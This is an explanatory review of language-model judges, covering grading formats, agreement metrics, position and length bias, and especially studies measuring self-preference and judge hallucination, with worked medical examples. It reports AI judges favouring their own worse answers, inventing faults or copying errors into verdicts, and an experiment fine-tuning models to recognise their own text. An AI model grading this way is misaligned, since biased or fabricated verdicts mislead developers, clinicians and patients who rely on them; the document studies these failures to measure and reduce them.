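# Self-preference and hallucination in language-model judges, and how prompting and fine-tuning reduce them

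## What a language-model judge does

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades or compares text, usually text that another language model wrote. The person running the evaluation gives the judge a question, an answer and some criteria, and treats its reply as the grade. Model developers use these grades to rank chatbots and as a reward in training. Medical researchers use judges to grade answers to patients' questions, diagnostic reasoning and clinical notes. The grade alone does not reveal some errors. A judge may favour text that it wrote itself (self-preference), or base a verdict on something false or absent, such as a fault that the answer does not have (judge hallucination).

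LLM judges came into use because the alternatives were too slow or too crude. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, call expert annotation the gold standard in medicine, but say its cost and slowness limit how much anyone can evaluate. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference answer, so they can give "Take ibuprofen with warfarin" a high score when the reference is "Never take ibuprofen with warfarin". Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

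The common method dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models compare chatbots' answers and checked the verdicts against human votes (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). Other groups were trying model judges at about the same time. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to maths. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The models in the study are long out of date, but its formats and prompts are still the usual starting point.

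### From the prompt to the verdict

A judge's prompt contains the task, the text to evaluate, the criteria and the format for the verdict. It may also contain a reference answer (one accepted as correct) or source material, such as the patient record behind a summary. In their default prompt for comparing two answers, Zheng and colleagues told the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. They asked for a brief explanation followed by "A", "B" or, for a tie, "C", which a program can then extract from the reply.

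Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin and have a fever. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding.

- Answer A: "Better not. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice, but check the dose with your pharmacist."
- Answer B: "Yes. Take 400 mg with food, drink plenty and rest. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days."

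A sound judge might handle the two answers as follows in the three main formats.

| Format | What the judge receives | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and both answers | "A is better" |
| Direct scoring | The question, one answer and a scale of 1 to 10 | 9 for A; in a separate run, 2 for B |
| Rubric-based evaluation | The question, one answer and a list of yes/no criteria | "Warns of bleeding": A yes, B no. "Names a safer drug": A yes, B no. "Says when to see a doctor": A no, B yes |

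Pairwise comparison detects small differences between answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question. Direct scoring needs only one run per answer, but Zheng and colleagues noted that it can miss subtle differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Rubrics at least show where an answer fell short. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 such criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Each criterion has a weight that the judge does not see. Some weights are negative, so the criterion "recommends ibuprofen without a warning" would lower answer B's score. A yes/no rubric avoids problems with answer order and score calibration because the judge sees one answer at a time and uses no numeric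 scale. Rubrics with several score levels are less safe. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that models tend to prefer levels at particular positions in the list.

### Reading the verdict as a probability

A language model does not produce a letter directly. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software selects one. At the place where the verdict belongs, the probabilities of "A" and "B" therefore carry more information than the letter itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, convert them into a score:

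score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 on a tie and other tokens. The first answer then scores 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. When the experimenter swaps the answers, so that the same text is now labeled B, it scores only 0.60 because of the order alone. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores, which gives 0.70 here.

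The same idea works for numeric scores. One can weight each number on the scale by its probability and take the mean, instead of taking the most likely number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the mean more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because taking the most likely token produces many ties.

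If a judge explains itself before giving its verdict, a high probability on the verdict token, even 0.99, is weak evidence that the decision was easy. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that the token then mostly copies a decision already made in the explanation. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pairwise ranking, the average spread of the distribution on one benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

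Reading the verdict from the first token, before the model has written anything, causes a different problem. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested small open models and found that three Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, they compared the likelier verdict token at that position with the verdict in the written reply. When they swapped the order of the answers, the first-token verdict switched to the other answer on 89.7% of pairs, and the written verdict did so on 47.5%. The first-token verdict had almost always favored whichever answer came first. Accuracy changed little in most conditions, so the shortcut does more harm to studies of bias than to everyday grading.

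Token probabilities are also poorly calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), answers with an average 3% chance of winning according to the token probabilities won 31% of the time. Asking the model to state a probability in words gave better-calibrated estimates. Many commercial models also no longer expose token probabilities. According to *VERDI* (2026), no version of Claude exposed them as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not when reasoning was on. Experimenters who use those judges have to count verdicts instead.

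Typed decision models, a newer product, return only a probability for each allowed option, so they leave no explanation to check. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), tested eight of them as judges. A typical one cost a thirty-seventh as much as an LLM judge of 2026, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places.

### Self-preference and hallucination

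Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the bias existed.

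Later work mostly uses the term self-preference for a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others. This tendency is hard to measure because a strong model often does write the better answer, so a judge that picks its own answer may be right. Style is another complication, since a model's text differs from other models' text in both style and quality, as Chae, Kim and colleagues point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). The clearest case is harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own output even though it is worse. When the judge also favours other models from the same developer or series, this is called family preference.

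Judge hallucination is a judgment that rests on something false or absent, whether an invented fault, a mistaken belief or a fabricated reason. In an early example from the MT-Bench study, a shopper buys books for $100, $90 and $90, and one assistant gives the total as $295. GPT-4, as the judge, listed the three amounts correctly, wrote that they add up to $295, and declared that assistant the winner. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question on its own, it correctly answered $280. The wrong answer in the prompt had apparently led the judge to make the same error.

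Self-preference depends on who wrote the text, whereas hallucination depends on what the judge gets wrong about the facts or the answers, and can happen whoever wrote them. Suppose a judge compares two answers to the warfarin question and prefers answer B. This is self-preference if the judge wrote B and would have marked down an equally bad answer from another model. It is hallucination if the judge prefers B because it treats ibuprofen as harmless with warfarin, or because it wrongly reports that answer A names no alternative drug.

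Self-preference and hallucination can be hard to tell apart in practice. Li and colleagues warn that a judge and a generator (the model whose output is being evaluated) from the same family tend to share gaps in knowledge. A model that wrongly treats ibuprofen as harmless in this case is likely to write answer B and then approve it. The resulting scores look the same as self-preference, although a factual error produced them.

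### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer regardless of quality.

A judge biased by length or position can appear to prefer its own answers, for instance if they happen to be longer or always come first. The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match. In a 2023 test on pairs of nearly identical answers, which are hard to judge consistently, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%.

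Recent models are much less sensitive to answer order, though there are exceptions. Lukassen and colleagues measured how much more often verdicts changed when they changed the order than when they resent the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Across 21 judges, the distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave highly repeatable verdicts, so rerunning it with the answers in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

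Length bias no longer has a fixed direction. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. But when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five LLM judges of 2026 chose the other answer noticeably often. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred expanded answers, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter ones. An experiment that corrects only for a preference for long answers may therefore correct in the wrong direction.

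### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest check on a judge is percent agreement, the share of cases in which it gives the same verdict as a human. It can flatter a judge badly. Imagine that a clinician and a judge each label 100 medical answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician: safe** | 75 | 10 |
| **Clinician: unsafe** | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 answers, so agreement is 80%. But each of them calls 85 answers safe, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would already agree often: on "safe" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and on "unsafe" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, together 74.5%. Cohen's kappa removes this share:

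kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The low value is consistent with the clinically important error, which is that the judge passed 10 of the 15 unsafe answers. A judge that called every answer safe would reach 85% agreement but a kappa of 0. If safe and unsafe answers had been equally common, 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Li and colleagues cite a study of real medical data with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

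The best-known agreement figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while two humans agreed on 81%. Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can explain only part of it, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues leave out of percent agreement but apparently keep in kappa. The original figures support this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 66% of first-turn votes, where random judges would agree on 33%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. Two humans agreed on 63%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but agreement was not good in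 either case when the call was close.

For numeric scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. Neither changes if the judge adds the same number of points to every score. If a clinician gives three answers 3, 5 and 7 points and the judge gives them 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, although the two never agree on a score. This doesn't affect a ranking of models, but it matters when an answer needs 7 points to reach a patient, because the judge would let through the one that the clinician scored 5.

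## Measuring self-preference and separating it from real quality

The number of times a judge picks its own answers does not show how many of those picks were right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, compares each answer with another model's, and picks its own 90 times. All 90 picks could be correct, but if only 70 of its 100 answers were better, at least 20 of the picks were wrong.

The raw self-win rate is this count as a share of all comparisons, and it depends heavily on the opponent. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, compared its solutions to 500 maths problems with those of seven other models. It picked its own solution 86.4% of the time against Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and 15.8% against GPT-4o. Most of this difference probably comes from how good the other models' solutions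 were.

Comparing the average score a judge gives itself with the average it gives others has the same weakness. Chae and colleagues had ten recent models choose story elements from a fixed list and then score all the selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections an average of 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, the largest gap among the ten. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections near the top.

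Family preference is hard to measure for the same reason. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that never score their own outputs, also treats adjusting for quality as central. Better measures therefore compare how often a judge picks its own answer with an estimate of how often that answer deserved to win.

### Tasks with a known answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks where a program can check which answer is right: competition maths (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and short Python programs that have to pass tests (MBPP+). Eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

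The most informative questions are those on which exactly one of the two answers is correct. For these, Chen, Wei and colleagues define two rates:

legitimate self-preference ratio = picks of own correct answer / all picks of own answer

harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP) = picks of own wrong answer / all questions on which the judge was wrong and the opponent right

A judge can have both a high legitimate ratio and a high HSPP. Suppose its answer is right on 95 of 100 such questions, and it picks its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 picks of its own answer are legitimate (96%), but it also picks its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B had similar values on MATH500, with a legitimate ratio of 97.3% and an HSPP of 86.2%.

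Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that better generators are better judges. However, part of this correlation comes from the test's design, because each judge compared its own answer with another. A strong model's own answer was usually the correct one, so the model would have looked accurate even if it had voted for itself every time.

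More worryingly, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong, which is harmful self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest judges, had an HSPP of 32.7% on MATH500 and 30.1% on MMLU, compared with 86.2% and 73.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. This pattern was weaker for code.

The 86.2% average is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally. Against five of them the rate was exactly 100%, which suggests only a handful of questions each. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the two stronger opponents on this task, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%.

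Pombal and colleagues later turned HSPP into a ratio for rubric-based judging, including on HealthBench. The medical evidence below includes their results. Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict lowers the rate, which the section on prompts covers.

### Two errors that can cancel out

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the rate at which a judge prefers itself minus the rate at which its answer is truly better. They then split it into two parts:

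Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is truly better. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, so it measures much the same thing as HSPP. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better. The first product measures how often the judge wrongly favours its own answer, and the second measures how often it fails to recognise that its own answer is better.

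Take a judge that compares its answers to 200 questions with an opponent's:

| The judge's own answer is | Questions | Judge picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| truly better | 120 | 108 |
| truly worse | 80 | 32 |

Here Acc is 120/200 = 0.60, LSP is 108/120 = 0.90 and ILSP is 32/80 = 0.40. The bias is therefore 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Counting directly gives the same result, because the judge picked itself on 140 of 200 questions (70%) and should have done so on 120 (60%).

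The net figure of 10 points comes from 44 wrong verdicts, 32 in the judge's favour and 12 against it, which partly cancel out. If the judge had picked itself on 100 of the 120 questions and 20 of the 80, its errors would have cancelled completely, giving a bias of zero despite 40 mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, which is 40% in this example.

### Ground truth from uninvolved judges

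No program can check whether advice is helpful or a translation reads well. For such tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the ground truth from three models that wrote neither answer: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The combined vote of these "gold" judges shows how often each model deserved to win. The DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is then

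DBG = win rate that the judge gives itself − win rate that the gold judges give it

One of their comparisons shows why it is better to compare a model's verdict with the gold judges' than with its opponent's. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%. Relative to the gold judges, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama underrated Qwen by 4.5. Comparing only the two contestants' verdicts would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

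A short derivation shows what the score measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers its own answer is σ(δ + b). Here δ is the true difference in quality, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. An unbiased judge would prefer the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions. If the bias is small and has little to do with the difference in quality, this is roughly

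DBG ≈ average slope of σ at δ × average b

The slope is steepest where the answers are equally good. A bias of b = 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points when δ = 0, but only about 1.5 points when δ = 3, because the judge's answer would win 95% of the time without the bias. DBG scores from evenly and unevenly matched pairs are therefore hard to compare, even if the gold judges are perfect.

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked the gold judges by asking people to compare answers from a large and a small Llama model to 100 prompts. People preferred the larger model on 63% of prompts, and the gold judges preferred it on 66%. People and gold judges agreed on 74% of individual prompts, for a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.43. This may be good enough for the DBG score, which needs only the overall win rate. The disagreement is a bigger problem for ILSP, which uses the gold votes to determine whether the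 judge won or lost each question.

Commercial models that hide their token probabilities are harder to test in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its verdict on 46.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues counted these pairs as ties and excluded them. On the remaining pairs, Haiku preferred its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the gold judges preferred Haiku's answer 88.0% of the time. The gold figure appears to cover all pairs. If so, the comparison is uneven, because the excluded pairs were probably the closest ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues say only that Haiku may favour itself.

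Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, also use third-party judges to adjust for quality. Roytburg and colleagues object that this method does not separate harmful from legitimate self-preference.

A high DBG score can also come from poor judging rather than self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1, so the researchers recommend larger models as less biased judges. But the 0.5-billion model may hardly be able to judge at all. If it picked answers at random, it would give itself about 50% of the wins. If the gold judges gave it 8%, its DBG score would be 42 points without any self-preference.

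### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates self-preference from real quality by using only pairs of answers rated about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

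Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times is its PIR (probabilistic inclination ratio). But a neutral judge would also pick its own answer in some pairs. To estimate how often, Yang and colleagues had the model compare equal answers from two other models, designated one of them as the target, and counted how often the model picked the target both times. This is the Null-PIR, and the measure of self-preference is

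self-preference = PIR − Null-PIR

Eight models had positive values, nine had negative ones and three were close to zero. The table shows five of the twenty. Its last column comes from a separate test on pairs where the winner led by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | Self-preference | Correct on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
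| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of its impartiality. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at spotting the better answer in clear-cut pairs, yet of all twenty models, LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Of the thirteen models that got at least 80% of the clear-cut pairs right, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08 and four favoured others by more than 0.08.

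The near-zero value for Llama-3.2-3B does not make it a fair judge, because it almost never picked the same answer in both orders and did no better than chance on clear-cut pairs. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, also scored close to chance on the clear-cut pairs (55% and 51%), but probably more because they had to answer with a single letter and no explanation than because they lacked ability.

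Subtracting the Null-PIR corrects well for position bias, but it does not remove general preferences, for instance for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their formula uses every pair of third-party answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so the Null-PIR equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. LongCat's Null-PIR of 0.434 means that it was consistent on about 87% of pairs. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, its PIR goes up but the Null-PIR does not rise to match. The difference then includes a preference for length that has nothing to do with authorship.

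The matching of answers is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the threshold for equality. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that Yang and colleagues had chosen difficult cases. When Yang and colleagues varied the threshold between 0 and 0.75, LongCat's value stayed between 0.266 and 0.336 and Claude's between −0.228 and −0.196, so random matching errors are unlikely to explain the results.

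A systematic difference in taste could still explain some of these values. Claude's negative value may mean that Claude is too hard on itself, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers. Telling these apart requires other judges' votes on the same pairs. If those judges also tend to vote against Claude's answers, Claude is not being too hard on itself.

### Another model's equally bad answer

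In the example with 200 questions, the judge's own answer was worse on 80, and the judge still picked it on 32 of those, or 40%. It may have favored those answers because it wrote them. But it may also find these questions hard to judge, since it failed to write the better answer to them.

To find out, one can replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the opponent's. Suppose the judge picks this answer on 28 of the 80 questions, or 35%. Then it would have made most of its errors even without its own answer in the comparison, and self-preference accounts for only 5 of the 40 percentage points.

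Roytburg and colleagues call this comparison the evaluator-quality baseline. For each question that the judge lost, they look for other models, or proxies, that lost to the same opponent on the same question. The measure is

excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks a proxy's losing answer)

They take the probabilities from the verdict tokens and average them over both answer orders, and over the proxies when there are several. A paired t-test then shows whether the excess is reliably above zero.

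With this baseline, they re-ran four earlier studies, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and Chen, Wang and colleagues, on 37,448 pairs in total. They conclude that the judges' uncertainty explains 89.6% of the previously measured self-preference. Just over half of the combinations of judge and task still showed a statistically significant excess over this baseline. The results vary widely, as the following examples show.

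| Judge | Task | Questions lost | Picks own losing answer | Excess over proxies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (everyday prompts) | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
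| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The headline figure of 89.6% matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in the 50 combinations other than news summaries. In 16 of these, the excess is negative, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the main conclusion still holds. But the average is a poor guide to any particular judge. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, picked its own losing answers on MMLU 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of that remain after the correction.

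The results for small models confirm the suspicion about the DBG score. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7 points, picked losing answers about half the time whether they were its own or another model's, so it was guessing. The 14-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of only 2.1 but an excess of 9.2 points. DBG therefore makes the smaller model look far more biased, even though only the larger one is biased when judged by the excess.

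On MMLU, the main pattern found by Chen, Wei and colleagues remained after the correction but was much smaller. The excess for the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, and the Llama models showed a similar rise. Seven of the 11 judges kept a significant excess on this task. All three judges tested on translation and on truthfulness also kept a significant excess, of 3.1 to 12.3 points. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges had a negative excess, including both 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and only the two largest Qwen models had a significant positive one.

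Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided the judges were, using the entropy of each vote, which is highest when the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were about as undecided about the proxies' losing answers, with a correlation of 0.85. This fits the explanation that most of the errors come from hard questions.

### How good is the match?

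The baseline works only if the judge's losing answer and the proxy's losing answer are about equally bad. Both lost to the same opponent, but one may be nearly right and the other nonsense. When a 72-billion-parameter model gets a question wrong, its answer may still be better argued than the wrong answers of smaller proxies. A judge that prefers the less bad answer would then pick its own losing answers more often than the proxies', even if it had no bias toward itself. This excess would grow with the size of the judge, as it does on MMLU.

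Roytburg and colleagues tested for this and found that judges with high win rates tended to have proxies with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85), so the matching works reasonably well on average. They also repeated the analysis for maths, MMLU and code with stricter rules for choosing proxies. One rule allowed only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other allowed only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They consider the results consistent.

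The three judges with the largest excess in the main analysis were Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and their excess stayed positive under both stricter rules for choosing proxies. But with the two closest proxies, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, which is no larger than its standard error. For Llama-3.3-70B, the excess was 4.4 points in the main analysis, 13.5 with proxies that gave the same wrong answer, and 2.1 with the two closest proxies. For four of the 11 judges, at least one of the stricter rules changed the sign of the excess. Some self-preference in the largest models seems likely, but its size depends a good deal on the choice of proxies.

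Poor matching may also explain the odd results for news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had negative values on both sets of news articles, from −17.8 to −22.8 points, so they picked other models' losing summaries far more often than their own. The proxies for GPT-4 included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, both much newer than GPT-4, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as the two judges, decided which summaries had lost, so family preference could also have affected the ground truth. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased against themselves.

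For the other open-ended tasks, the ground truth came from the three gold judges of Chen, Wang and colleagues. Kappa between any two of them was 0.60 to 0.68. Each gold judge's agreement with the majority was higher, at 0.77 to 0.84, partly because its own vote counts towards the majority. When the gold judges wrongly label a judge's own answer as worse, a judge that correctly picks that answer appears to be favouring itself. The gold judges also mislabel the proxies' answers, so the subtraction removes some of the resulting error, but not all of it if the gold judges misjudge one model's style more often than another's.

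Subtracting the baseline can also remove part of the bias being measured. If judges favour text that resembles their own, one of the explanations in the next section, they will also favour proxies that write similarly, so the proxies' rate will include some of that bias. Roytburg and colleagues checked the most obvious case by leaving out proxies from the judge's own family. This made little difference, but models from different developers can still resemble each other.

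The subtraction also removes errors caused by false beliefs. A judge that wrongly treats ibuprofen as safe with warfarin will pick another model's answer recommending it as readily as its own, so the excess is zero. That is the right result for a study of self-preference, but anyone relying on the judge still gets a wrong verdict. In the worked example, the judge still picks the worse answer on 32 of 80 questions, and an outside judge of similar skill would probably make most of the same mistakes. The full 40% error rate matters more than the 5 points of self-preference when deciding whether a judge is good enough to use.

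### Tests on newer models

Most of the judges in the re-run studies date from 2024 or earlier. Chae and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the story selections described above. Their statistical model adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. With all ten judges, the remaining preference for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. Without two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores, it was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

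This average may hide preferences in opposite directions, as in the results of Yang and colleagues. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ from judge to judge, it varied considerably, though the average was still not significantly different from zero. Judges also scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it their own than when the prompt attributed it to another model, regardless of its actual source.

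By contrast, a medical study from late 2026, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found self-preference in all eight of the recent models it tested. The models ranked their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions without knowing who wrote them. The study then compared the rank each answer received from its own author with the average rank it received from the other seven judges. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference, but a judge's taste can, because a model may write the kind of answer that it also rates highly. The medical answers were full texts with each model's own wording and layout, whereas the story selections all came from the same list of ready-made sentences.

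## Why judges favour their own text

Most evaluation prompts do not reveal who wrote an answer, so a judge that favours its own text must be responding to something in the text. It may recognise the text as its own, or it may score familiar text higher whoever wrote it. When a prompt does name the writer, the label alone may change the score. Judges may also favour text from related models, which share their developer or training data. Several experiments on these explanations were done before Roytburg and colleagues found that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for most measured self-preference. Some of the self-preference measured in those experiments was therefore probably ordinary error.

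### Self-recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one from another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. The recognition score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary when asked which it had written. The preference score is the same average for the preference question. Both scores are averaged over the two possible orders of the summaries, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

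GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference on XSUM, and 0.75 and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 stayed closer to chance. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. As a control, they trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels. Some of the results for GPT-3.5 were:

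| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Pick own summary (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Pick own summary (CNN) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Pick summary with more vowels (CNN) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Pick longer summary (CNN) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |

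Self-preference rose with self-recognition, even on the dataset the model had not been trained on. Models fine-tuned on the control tasks followed the same trend. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had no confounding side effects, and call their results initial evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference.

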